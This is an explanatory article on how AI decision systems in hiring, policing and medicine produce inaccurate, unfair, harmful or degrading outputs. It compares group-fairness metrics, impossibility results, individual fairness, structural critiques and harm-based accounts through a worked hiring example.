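# Degrading and harmful outputs of AI systems and the standards used to judge them

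## What harmful and degrading outputs are

Employers, police forces, hospitals, lenders and welfare offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score, rank, label and describe people. Some of the results are false, some deprive people of jobs, loans or treatment, and some present a person as worth less than other people. The words "biased", "unfair", "harmful" and "degrading" describe different faults in these results, although researchers and regulators often use them interchangeably. An engineer who fixes one fault may leave the others untouched.

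A *decision system* is an AI system whose output about a person helps someone make a decision about that person, or determines the decision by itself. The *output* is the score, label, ranking, recommendation, image or text that the system returns. The *affected person* is the person the output is about or the person the decision affects.

### From data to decision

Before any human sees a result, a decision system filters the data for relevance, draws inferences from what remains and returns a prediction or a recommended decision, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) explains in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The data can be about people other than the person affected. In 2020 Ofqual, the British exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving grades based on each school's past results, so a student could be marked down because of how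 earlier pupils at the same school had done. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how people should oversee AI systems, gives a hiring example in which applicants record video answers to interview questions. A transcription module turns the speech into text. An evaluation module, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants and their answers, turns the text into a "fit" score from 0 to 100 per cent. A hiring manager then decides whom to invite to an in-person interview, and may ignore the score. If the first module garbles an answer, the second module scores the garbled answer. Poor audio makes the transcription worse, and it is worse still when the applicant's first language is not English. The resulting errors can lower the score, and a manager who looks only at the score won't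 see them.

The manager's freedom to ignore the score may not keep the decision human in practice. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. When staff do this, a faulty output is likely to lead to a faulty decision. Some scholars call this arrangement "quasi-automation", and the EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as though it were deciding alone.

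### Four faults in one case

An invented case, loosely based on the hiring example above, shows where the different faults occur. A company interviews 1,000 people for bookkeeping jobs by video, in English, which is not the first language of 200 of them. The company's system transcribes each interview, computes a score from 0 to 100 and generates a one-line comment for the hiring manager, who invites everyone with a score of 60 or more. One of the 200, a woman with long experience as a bookkeeper, gets a 38 and the comment "Heavy accent, probably not capable of complex work," and the manager does not invite her. Two trained interviewers who listened to the recording would have given her about 70.

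The score is *inaccurate*. An output is inaccurate when it does not match the fact it is supposed to report or predict, which here is her suitability for the job. A competent judge could establish this from her recording alone.

Nobody could tell from her score alone whether the system is *unfair*, meaning that it treats people differently without a reason that justifies the difference. One has to compare the 200 with the other 800 to find out. Suppose the transcription module gets three times as many words wrong for the 200, and their scores drop as a result. The system then puts them at a disadvantage unrelated to bookkeeping, and the fault lies in the pattern of outputs across applicants. The comment is further evidence, since it cites her accent as a reason for the low rating.

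Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) distinguish these two faults in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, listing the risk of inaccurate classifications alongside ethical concerns such as unfair outputs. The hiring example in Gaube and colleagues, which Langer co-wrote, conflates them by explaining unfair discrimination as a rating of an applicant's fit below the applicant's actual suitability. This explanation works as shorthand for the main danger in that example, but as a definition it is both too broad and too narrow. It would count a random crackle on the line that lowered one applicant's score by ten points as discrimination, but not a system that rated everyone correctly and then required a higher score from the 200.

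*Harm* is a setback to a person's interests. Here the harm is the lost interview, which came after the score. If the manager had ignored the score and listened to the recording, the score would still have been inaccurate, but she would not have lost the opportunity.

The comment is *degrading* because it presents her as a person of lower worth and treats her way of speaking as the sign of it. It also makes a false prediction about her work, but better accuracy alone would not prevent all degradation. A comment that only jeered at how she talks would still insult her, even though a fact-checker would find nothing to correct.

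Each fault can also occur with the other three absent. The variants below alter the constructed case so that only one remains.

| Fault that remains | What happens in the variant |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate | A random microphone fault lowers an applicant's score from 80 to 70. The manager invites him anyway, and the comment field is empty. |
| Unfair | All scores are correct, but for no reason the system recommends first-week applicants from 50 points and second-week applicants only from 60. A second-week applicant with 55 has already withdrawn and loses nothing. |
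| Harmful | An applicant who cannot do the work gets a correct score of 30 under the same rule as everyone else, and loses a job she badly wanted. |
| Degrading | Scores and recommendations are correct and the rule is equal. The comment field jeers at every applicant's manner of speaking, and nobody ever opens it. |

### Harm and wrong

The applicant in the third row suffers a real loss but has little reason to blame the company. The explanation rests on a distinction between harms and wrongs that *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) takes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. For Feinberg, a harm is a setback to an interest, and an interest is anything in which a person has a stake, though this account has its own difficulties. A *wrong* is unjust treatment, by which he means morally indefensible conduct. Someone who attacks another person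 without provocation and is badly injured in return has been harmed but not wronged.

Diberardino and colleagues complain that most writers on algorithms leave harm undefined, and that even some who cite Feinberg erase his distinction by defining harm as a *wrongful* setback. Writers who use that definition overlook two kinds of case.

The first kind is harm without wrong. If a company has to lay people off and an automated system justifiably selects a certain employee, the loss may be severe, but the employee has no moral claim against the decision. An inaccurate output can also harm someone without wronging them. A false alarm from a cancer-screening algorithm may harm the patient, but nobody has wronged her unless using the algorithm was unjustified, for instance because it went against the clinical evidence or best practice.

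Wrongs without harm are rarer. Diberardino and colleagues adapt an example from the bioethicist John Banja, in which a qualified job seeker applies to two companies. Company A's hiring algorithm rejects the application because the job seeker belongs to a group that the law protects from discrimination. Company B makes an offer, which the job seeker gladly accepts. The job seeker disliked Company A and would have turned it down, so in their own view they have lost nothing, but Company A has still discriminated against them.

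A second offer has some value even to a person who means to refuse it, because it strengthens her bargaining position with Company B, and Feinberg himself thought that few wrongs are wholly free of harm. The distinction still holds, however. Company A's conduct is objectionable because of its reason for the rejection, which is equally bad whether the lost bargaining power is worth nothing or a month's pay.

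Their other example is less persuasive. A commercial algorithm assigned extra care to patients in a large hospital system, but it used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was, which biased it against Black patients. Diberardino and colleagues hold that the white patients, who gained from the error, were wronged too, because they received unjust treatment within the same system. It is hard to see which moral claim of the white patients anyone breached. The Black patients were both harmed and wronged, as people are in most of the cases that cause worry.

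A harm does not by itself oblige anyone to make amends, whereas a wrong implies that someone failed in a duty. Diberardino and colleagues therefore argue that designers should not build a system that can reasonably be expected to produce wrongs, and should work to reduce harms where only harms are expected. The distinction also helps determine whom to blame. An earthquake can harm people but cannot wrong them, though a builder who cut corners can. Similarly, the bookkeeper's complaint is against the company that relied on the score, and perhaps against the developer who sold a transcription module without checking how well it handled accents.

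She was both harmed and wronged, because she lost the interview and the company could not defend the reason. If the company had taken proper care and a freak fault on the line had still caused the low score, she might have been harmed without being wronged.

### Lost opportunities and lowered standing

Machine learning researchers have their own vocabulary for the effects of outputs. It began in 2017, when Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative harms from representational harms. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks for *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023) and kept both terms among their five main types of harm.

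*Allocative harm* occurs when a system unfairly withholds opportunities or resources, such as jobs, housing, credit or health care. In the literature, the people harmed mostly belong to historically marginalised groups.

*Representational harm* is harm caused by the way a social group is depicted, labelled or left out. One kind is demeaning, in which a group is "cast as being lower status and less deserving of respect", a phrase Shelby and colleagues take from earlier work.

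The bookkeeper's lost interview is an allocative harm because it resulted from unfair transcription. The comment is a harm of the second kind because it demeans everyone who speaks as she does. Each kind of harm can lead to the other. For example, a manager who reads many such comments may start to discount accented applicants regardless of their scores.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) points out that writers on AI use "harm" sometimes for what a system does and sometimes for what happens in the world as a result. To separate the two, the paper uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between the words of an utterance, the act someone performs in uttering them, and the effects that follow. "Can you pass the salt?" is a string of five words, a request, and, if it works, the cause of someone passing the salt. On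 this scheme, the comment about the accent is an act of demeaning, and the harm is its effect, which is to reinforce a social hierarchy.

Corvi and colleagues hold that this cementing happens when a system generates the output, before anyone's beliefs or feelings change. If so, the comment does harm even in a file that nobody opens. That conclusion seems hasty, since it is not obvious what an unread sentence cements. Still, their separation of act from effect helps distinguish "degrading", which describes how an output treats or presents a person, from "harmful", which describes the output's consequences.

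### A word without a definition

Gaube and colleagues distinguish technical risks of AI from normative ones, which arise when a system's behaviour leads to "unfair, discriminatory, degrading, or privacy-violating outcomes". They do not define "degrading" or use it in this sense again, and the five works they cite for the list are, judging by their titles, about bias, privacy and ethics in medicine. In their hiring example, overseers are asked to look for inadequate and discriminatory evaluations, but not degrading ones. An overseer who followed the example exactly would have grounds to question the bookkeeper's 38 but no instruction about the sentence beside it.

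Related terms are only partly helpful. Anna Lauren Hoffmann, whose work Diberardino and colleagues discuss, writes of "dignitary harm", an affront to a person's self-respect. The phrase about lower status and less respect instead concerns how an output portrays a group. If the bookkeeper never learns of the comment, her self-respect is intact, but the comment still portrays people like her in the same way.

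An output can be degrading without containing a sentence as blunt as hers. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that online searches for first names associated with Black people brought up a greater share of advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names associated with white people. Shelby and colleagues class this as demeaning, though the individual advertisements may not have contained a word about anyone's worth. Anyone who agrees or disagrees with them must be relying on some standard beyond the wording to judge whether an output is degrading.

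## Judging outputs by equal treatment of groups

A *normative standard* is a rule for telling acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. Equal treatment is the most mathematically developed of these standards. Under it, an output is unacceptable when the system treats people worse because of their group. Its defenders hold that anyone with the right data can check for this.

Thomsen's *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination* defines discrimination in a way that fits automated decisions as well as human ones. Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats members of a group differently because of their membership, and this disadvantages them in some respect, such as employment. Indirect discrimination works through some other feature, as when an employer refuses to hire anyone below average height and so turns away more women than men. The company's interview system resembles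 the height rule. It has no record of anyone's first language, but its transcription module gets more words wrong for one group than for the other.

Numerical checks are most useful when nobody outside the company can inspect the system. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes tests that need only three facts about each person: their group, the system's output and the true outcome. A system can therefore fail the tests even if the vendor keeps its code and training data secret. Hiding group membership from the system doesn't prevent unequal treatment, because other data reveal the group, as an accent does in a recording. The paper also argues that requiring equal error rates shifts the burden of bad predictions from the disadvantaged group to the organisation making the decisions, giving an incentive to improve them to the party that can.

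### Three measures in one hiring round

Suppose the company repairs its transcription module, and trained interviewers then assess all 1,000 applicants. They judge 400 of the 800 native speakers and 60 of the 200 non-native speakers suitable for the job. The share of suitable people in a group is its *base rate*, which is 50% for native speakers and 30% for non-native speakers. In both groups, the repaired system passes 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones.

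*Equal selection rates*, also called demographic parity, require the system to pass the same share of each group. The repaired system passes 400 of the 800 native speakers (50%) and 76 of the 200 others (38%). *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the four-fifths rule from American employment law, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. The repaired system falls just below that threshold, since 38 is 76% of 50.

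*Equal error rates* require that suitable people have the same chance of passing in both groups, and that unsuitable people also have the same chance as each other in both groups. The repaired system meets this measure exactly.

*Equal precision* requires that the same share of those who pass in each group are suitable. That share is 80% among native speakers (320 out of 400) and 63% among the others (48 out of 76).

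To raise precision among the 200 applicants to 80% while still passing 48 suitable people, the system could pass only 12 unsuitable ones. It would then pass 8.6% of the group's 140 unsuitable applicants, compared with 20% of unsuitable native speakers, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

| | 800 native speakers | 200 others, equal error rates | 200 others, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
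| Suitable people who pass | 320 of 400 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Unsuitable people who pass | 80 of 400 (20%) | 28 of 140 (20%) | 12 of 140 (8.6%) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 30% |
| Precision | 80% | 63% | 80% |

Equal precision also widens the gap in selection rates. The company could not achieve equal precision while holding false passes at 20%, because even a system that passed all 60 suitable people and 28 unsuitable ones would have a precision of only 68%.

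### Why the measures conflict

The trouble does not come from the numbers chosen for the example. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation ties the quantities together for any pass-or-fail decision. In the terms of the hiring case, where *p* is the base rate:

share of unsuitable who pass = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of suitable who pass

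For native speakers, the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For the others, *p* / (1 − *p*) falls to 0.43, which lowers the result to 8.6%. If two groups have equal precision but different base rates, at least one of the error rates must differ between them.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result about three conditions for scores that state a probability. The scores must be *calibrated* in each group, so that 70% of the people to whom the system gives a 70% chance of being suitable are suitable. The average score of suitable people must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of unsuitable people. No method of scoring meets all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A method can meet them approximately only if it predicts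 almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal. The theorem also applies to scores given by a panel of human interviewers.

Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that Black and white defendants rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova examined the same data, in which 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and showed that because these rates differed, a tool with the property Northpointe described would have to produce some imbalance in errors between the two groups.

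Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recall in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers on educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s. They also prove that when base rates are unequal, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy even two of the three families of measure at once. This result applies to whole scores, and a single pass mark can still satisfy measures from two families. For example, the company could pass 30% of each group at 80% precision, but it would then pass 48% of the suitable native speakers and 80% of the suitable others.

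Their main theorem is that no finite set of measures can prove a system fair, because wherever two groups' data differ, some further measure will show a difference. The proof is sound, but it counts every statistical difference as a possible unfairness, so the measure a system fails may be one that nobody has reason to care about.

Some philosophers have tried to avoid the conflict between calibration and equal error rates by weakening calibration. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, found that one weaker condition still conflicts with equal error rates. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, then found another weaker condition that is compatible with them.

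### Which measure matters

Long (2020) points out in *Fairness in machine learning* that the conflict is a moral dilemma only if each of the competing measures captures something important. Long rejects equality of false positive rates, which in the hiring case are the shares of unsuitable people who pass. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives one reason to doubt this measure, which is that a group's rate depends on who else is in the group. If 60 more people from the smaller group apply with no knowledge of bookkeeping and the system rejects them all, the group's rate falls from 20% (28 of 140) to 14% (28 of 200), even though the system treats the earlier applicants the same as before.

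The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that a fair system need not satisfy most of the statistical measures of fairness. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with three colleagues. They argue that morally different kinds of prediction call for different measures.

The hiring case supports some version of that reply. The company could reach the last column of the table only with a system that distinguished suitable from unsuitable applicants better among the 200 than among the 800. Raising the pass mark for the 200 to equalize precision would also fail some of the 48 suitable people, harming applicants like the bookkeeper. Unequal precision has a drawback too. Kleinberg and colleagues note that when the same score means different things in two groups, the person using it has an incentive to treat the groups differently, and a manager who wastes 28 of 76 interviews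 may start to distrust everyone with an accent. Still, an equal chance for suitable people seems the more important measure in this case, because a wrongly rejected applicant loses a job, while a wasted interview takes an hour of the company's time.

The weights would be different in a criminal court, where a false positive can mean prison. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) observe that the measures are attractive because they are "context-free", and that for the same reason they do not specify whose errors matter or how harm grows with mistakes.

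### What one applicant's score cannot show

The repaired system still rejects 12 of the 60 suitable applicants in the smaller group and 80 of the 400 suitable native speakers, which is 20 percent of each. A wrong score like the bookkeeper's 38 can therefore occur even when error rates are equal, and only comparing applicants can reveal a pattern.

The number of applicants has to be fairly large. If 80% of suitable people in a group truly pass, a sample of ten will include six or fewer passes about one time in eight, just by chance. Even with all 60, chance can move the measured rate between roughly 70% and 90%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that audits with a fixed threshold, such as the four-fifths rule, raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. He proposes tests that adapt to the size of the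 group and show when there is too little data to support a finding.

Large numbers can mislead as well. Ferrara describes systems in which a group gains on one feature and loses on another, so that the totals match. The interview system might deduct points for an accent and add points for speaking several languages. Selection rates could then be equal even though the system penalized accents.

The data may make groups appear to be treated equally when they are not. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

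### Similar people, similar outputs

Group measures can also be equal when individuals are treated badly. If the company passed half of the 200 by drawing lots, the selection rates would match, but an experienced bookkeeper would have the same chance as someone who could not add. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) used cases like this to argue for *individual fairness*, the principle that a system should give similar outputs to people who are similar with respect to the task.

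The definition of fairness in "Fairness Through Awareness" starts with a distance between any two people, from 0 if they are alike to 1 if they are entirely different. In its simplest form, it requires that the chances of any outcome for two people differ by no more than the distance between them. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of an interview, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

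Whether scores satisfy individual fairness depends on how the distance between applicants is measured. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) considers two applicants with a year's experience each, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's, and there is no obvious number for the distance between them. The bookkeeper's case is harder. If the company counts fluent, unaccented English as part of job ability, she is far from a native speaker with the same experience, and individual fairness permits the gap in their scores, but if accent is irrelevant, the same gap is a violation. Someone has to decide whether accent matters before applying the definition or using software to monitor individual fairness.

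Dwork and colleagues wanted the distance to be public and open to revision, and suggested that a regulator or civil rights organisation might supply it. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) calls the need for such a measure the most significant barrier to using the idea. It suggests asking a fair-minded human arbiter to judge a limited number of pairs and extending those judgements to everyone else. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) is more sceptical, since people disagree about what similarity is as well as how to measure it. An arbiter would give the company a usable number, but the 200 people could reasonably question how the arbiter was chosen.

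Agreeing on a distance would still not be enough because, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge, a system that treats everybody identically always satisfies the definition. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) reports the philosopher Will Fleisher's point that a company can comply by rejecting every applicant.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the two kinds of fairness express the same moral concerns, although many researchers assume they conflict. It attributes apparent conflicts to unstated assumptions about the purpose of a decision and the sources of inequality. This fits the bookkeeper's case, where both approaches leave open whether the company may count her accent against her.

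### The injustice outside the figures

All of these calculations took the base rates as given. Suppose the smaller group has fewer suitable applicants because local colleges turned away students with foreign accents. The repaired system would still have equal error rates. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* lists this as a known gap in the measure, which can miss unfairness when group membership has affected people's qualifications.

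In *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, Kassam and Marino (2022) argue that a system should be judged by whether using it adds to social stratification or reduces it. They write about race in the United States and draw on structural theories, according to which an act is racist if it helps to sustain a racial hierarchy, whatever anyone intended. A hiring system that learns from past promotions could fail this test even if it predicts equally well for every group, because it may still favour the group that employers have always promoted. The test can also justify different pass marks for different groups.

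*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) extends the structural criticism to language. Systems that rate speech or writing may treat one variety of English as normal and another, such as African American Language, as ungrammatical. Equalising the error rates does not change that ranking. Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, adds that fairness measures equalise one resource at one moment, among people who were in a position to apply. For example, someone who gave up on bookkeeping after the college turned her away is not counted in either the 800 or the 200.

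Defenders of the measures can reply that they were never meant to be used alone. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) interprets them as measures of how far a set of decisions departs from what a theory of justice requires. On this reading, a measure can detect structural injustice, but only if it appears in the system's own data, which still leaves out people who never applied.

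A more combative reply is that adding to an unjust pattern is not always wrong. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm lends less often to a minority, though the difference disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. The minority does worse on those factors because of injustice in schools, housing and work. The bank's lending widens the wealth gap, but its predictions are accurate, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it acts wrongly. Calling the algorithm biased amounts to demanding that the bank change it, and the paper holds that nobody may make such a demand in public life if others can reasonably reject it.

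This reply also creates a problem for defenders of parity, because demands for equal selection rates or equal error rates rest on contested views about equality too, and would have to pass the same test. A better, narrower defence is that the measures can detect disadvantages that the company's own system adds, such as those from faulty transcription, and the company plainly has to answer for those. Error rates cannot settle whether the company also has a duty to offset what the colleges did.

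### When every applicant gets the insult

Finally, suppose the system's written comments mock the way all 1,000 applicants speak. The three group measures concern who passes, so the comments do not affect them. Counting the insults as outputs would show no disparity, because the rate is 100% in both groups. Individual fairness is also satisfied, since similar applicants receive similar comments. If the system had mocked only the 200, the company could have restored parity by having it mock the other 800 too. This is a version of what philosophers call the levelling-down objection.

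The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, which concern how a person fares relative to others, from non-comparative ones. Parity measures can capture only the comparative kind. A native speaker who reads a mocking remark about his voice has a complaint even if every other applicant got the same remark, or if he were the only applicant. Naudts makes a related point about systems that produce good material outcomes but still misrepresent people.

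A defender of parity might answer that the same jeer is not the same treatment, because it may mean something different to someone whom strangers have mocked for her accent for years than to a native speaker. That could well be true, and it would give the 200 a comparative complaint. But the argument relies on a judgement about what the words mean or how much they hurt, which the pass rates do not measure, and it gives the other 800 no grounds for complaint.

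## Judging outputs by the harm they do

Under the harm-based standard, an output is objectionable because it leaves people worse off, and only to the extent that it does. A bookkeeper who lost an interview because of a garbled transcript can object that the system left her worse off, without comparing her score with anyone else's. Differences between groups matter only when they cause such harm or are evidence of it. Harm is a reason against an output, but other reasons can outweigh it, as when a correct low score keeps an unsuitable applicant from getting the job.

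### Worse off than what?

Applying this standard requires a theory of harm, which Slavny and Parr (2015), in *Harmless Discrimination*, divide into two parts. The *currency* of harm is the good a person can lose, and the *measure* is the comparison used to determine how much of it she has lost. In Feinberg's account, the currency is a person's interests, which include bodily integrity, a tolerable social environment and some freedom from coercion. His measure is counterfactual, so an output harms a person if she is worse off than she would have been without it. The bookkeeper would have been interviewed if the manager had listened to the recording instead of reading the score of 38, so the score harmed her.

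Diberardino and colleagues recall that Feinberg excluded from harm "hurts" and "offenses", which people dislike but which impede no interest. If the bookkeeper winces at the sentence about her accent and forgets it by evening, she has suffered a hurt rather than a harm.

Suppose the manager dislikes foreign accents and would have rejected her within seconds of hearing the recording. She would not have got an interview even without the score, so on the counterfactual test the score did not harm her. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect or a worse one. The manager's prejudice would still be a poor defence of a faulty system.

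One way to avoid this problem is to ask what the score caused. *What it means for an event to harm* contrasts the counterfactual account with a causal one, on which an event harms someone if it causes her to be worse off, and proposes a version with a historical baseline. The score caused the rejection, while the manager's prejudice never affected the outcome. But "worse off" still needs a comparison, and if the comparison is with her position beforehand, she is no worse off, because she had no interview before the score and none after it.

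Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who has developed the harm-based account of discrimination in most detail, considers changing the comparison instead. We could compare her situation with a world in which nobody discriminates from that moment on, or with one in which everyone else acts permissibly. In either world the manager gives her a fair hearing and invites her, so the score did harm her. But we must then know which acts are permissible before we can tell who was harmed, and Feinberg separated harm from wrong to avoid this. In *Harm and Discrimination*, Berndt Rasmussen proposes comparing how people are treated rather than their levels of well-being, which might let a careless assessment count as a harm whatever its outcome.

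Pre-emption is less troubling when the other cause involves no wrongdoing. If the company had run out of money and cancelled the post the next day, the low score would not have left her worse off. She could still object that the company judged her on words she never said.

### Choosing the alternative

The comparison also depends on what would replace the system. The repaired system wrongly rejects 12 of the 60 suitable non-native speakers. Suppose that without any system the company could see only half the applicants, chosen by lot, so about 30 of the 60 would miss out. Suppose also that a hurried manager listening to recordings would wrongly reject 18 of the 60, and a system trained on more accented speech would wrongly reject 6. The repaired system is then much better than the lottery and somewhat better than the manager, but it wrongly rejects six more people than the system trained on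 more accented speech would.

Thomsen's *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* treats a human decision-maker as an alternative on a par with a differently trained model. On this view, a system causes harm if the organisation could do better without it. This seems the right comparison for a company deciding what to buy, because otherwise a vendor could excuse almost any system by pointing to a bad manager. It does not settle which alternatives count as available, since the better system might need a year of new recordings.

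Totals can also hide individual losses. Even if the system rejects six fewer suitable people than the manager would, it may reject some whom the manager would have invited. If the bookkeeper is one of them, she is worse off, and other people's gains don't help her.

Another objection to counting lost opportunities as harms, discussed by Klocksiem (2022), is that the counterfactual account wrongly treats a failure to benefit someone as a harm. If Batman decides against buying Robin new golf clubs, Robin is worse off than he would otherwise have been, but it would be odd to say that Batman harmed him. An employer might likewise say that rejecting an applicant doesn't harm her, since the job was never hers. The comparison is weaker if the employer invited applications and promised to assess them, because applicants then have a stake in a competent assessment. But under the plain counterfactual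 test, every unsuccessful applicant is harmed, including those the employer assessed perfectly.

### Interests people have given up

Suppose one of the 200 has had so many rejections that she no longer wants skilled work. She applies because an adviser tells her to, gets a wrongly low score, and doesn't mind. If harm means being kept from what one wants, the score has not harmed her. Diberardino and colleagues call this the problem of *adaptive preferences*, wishes that people have scaled down to fit their circumstances. Someone with such preferences may not feel a loss that would be obvious to reasonable people.

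Slavny and Parr describe a philosopher, Diane, who works on a book for ten years, then becomes a nihilist and stops caring about it. A colleague who admires the manuscript plans to publish it, but another colleague destroys it first, and Diane never finds out. Slavny and Parr think it is at least arguable that the destruction harms her, because it frustrates a valuable achievement. On that view, harm can be *objective*, meaning it need not frustrate any desire, and *non-experiential*, meaning the person need not notice it.

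Under an objective theory, the discouraged applicant's loss counts as a harm, but someone else has to say what is good for her. A cautious version would count the lost option as a harm and let her decide its value. She might have wanted skilled work again after a single encouraging interview, and the false score made that less likely.

### The levelling-down objection

Thomsen begins his account of indirect discrimination by arguing that none of the parity measures explains what is bad about it. The philosopher Derek Parfit made famous the *levelling-down objection* to egalitarianism. The objection is that equality sometimes requires making some people worse off and nobody better off.

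A variation on the hiring case shows this. Suppose a software update halves the share of suitable native speakers whom the repaired system wrongly rejects, from 20% (80 people) to 10% (40 people), but leaves the rate for other suitable applicants at 20% (12 people). Suppose also that the company has a job for everyone who does well at interview, and that its engineers cannot reduce the 12 any further. They can then restore parity only by undoing the update. The system would reject 40 more suitable people, and none of the 12 would gain an interview.

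Thomsen gives the example of a hospital whose system labels tumours as malignant or benign. In one version, the system correctly diagnoses 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nobody can raise the lower figure, so equal accuracy would require misdiagnosing more majority patients. In another, half of the majority's tumours are malignant but only a fifth of the minority's. Even a perfect system would then diagnose cancer at different rates in the two groups, and equal rates would require false diagnoses.

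Thomsen's last version concerns the balance between kinds of error. In it, untreated cancer kills majority patients but not minority patients. The system makes equally many mistakes in both groups, but gives the majority more false alarms and the minority more missed cancers. The hospital could equalise the balance by giving the majority fewer false alarms and more missed cancers. Some majority patients would then avoid needless treatment, but others would die, and no minority patient would be better off. Thomsen concludes that there is sometimes no reason at all to pursue parity, so its absence cannot be what makes indirect discrimination bad.

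Some egalitarians accept that levelling down is better in one respect, because the result is more equal. Thomsen answers that these egalitarians care about how people's whole lives go, and that diagnostic error rates are a poor guide to that. Parity measures also don't take into account who is privileged, so equalising a rate may mean taking something from people who already have less.

The hospital cases show that parity is not worth having for its own sake. They support Thomsen's general conclusion less strongly, since a gap might be bad in some settings and not in others. Suppose the vendor halved the errors for native speakers because it tested its update only on them. The 200 could complain that the vendor took less care with them, and undoing the update would not address that complaint. Someone who believes in equal care can therefore oppose levelling down and still object to the gap.

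### Harm in place of parity

Thomsen holds that indirect unequal treatment is morally bad when and because it causes harm. How much harm a label does depends on the decision that follows. In a hospital, an error in either direction is bad for the patient, so patients want accuracy. At a parole hearing, a high-risk label is bad for the offender even if it is correct, and a mistaken low-risk label is good for the offender. Offenders therefore care more about the direction of errors than about their number. Thomsen suggests that this is why equal accuracy appeals to people in some settings and an equal balance of errors in others. Hiring resembles parole, because an applicant with a low score loses an opportunity whether or not she deserves the score.

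Whether a bad label is a harm depends, on Thomsen's account, on whether it could have been avoided. If better training would spare some of the 12 suitable applicants a bad label without making the native speakers worse off, the system plainly harms those applicants. If no training could spare any of them, and no other method would do better, Thomsen holds that the unequal treatment arguably does not harm them.

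In the hardest case, which lies between these, the developers can reduce errors in one group only by adding errors in the other. Thomsen's example is a university that admits the 100 applicants its system ranks highest. Exactly 100 people get in no matter how the developers train the system. Suppose the company also has only 100 interviews to offer, and can tune its system to invite either 90 native speakers and 10 others, or 80 and 20. In both cases 900 people miss out. Thomsen calls this challenge "Musical chairs". Retraining changes who loses but not how many, so a harm-based account seems to give no reason to prefer either setting, even if the losers come disproportionately from a minority.

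The levelling-down objection is also weaker when the number of places is fixed. If the company has a set number of jobs, rejecting another 40 suitable native speakers helps the candidates who get those jobs instead, some of whom may belong to the 200. The objection is strongest where one person's good result takes nothing from anyone else, as with a diagnosis.

### Who loses more

Thomsen answers the challenge by pointing out that the same bad result does not harm everyone equally. Some people are individually vulnerable. An applicant with no savings and few other openings loses more from a rejection than one with three offers. Members of minorities are more often vulnerable in this way, partly because of past discrimination, so moving rejections onto them can increase the total harm even if the number of rejections stays the same. Thomsen adds that the argument is stronger if, as some philosophers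 believe, harm to people who are already badly off matters more.

Groups can be vulnerable too. Thomsen imagines a hospital that uses its system to diagnose majority patients but flips a coin for minority patients. The coin flips would cause misdiagnoses, and minority patients who learned of them would also reasonably feel humiliated. Other people might take the practice as a sign that the minority matters less, and the resulting stigma and distrust would affect people who had never been to the hospital. Unequal treatment by a hiring system could have similar effects. Because these harms come from the inequality itself, Thomsen accepts that developers sometimes have reason to give up a little accuracy for more equal treatment.

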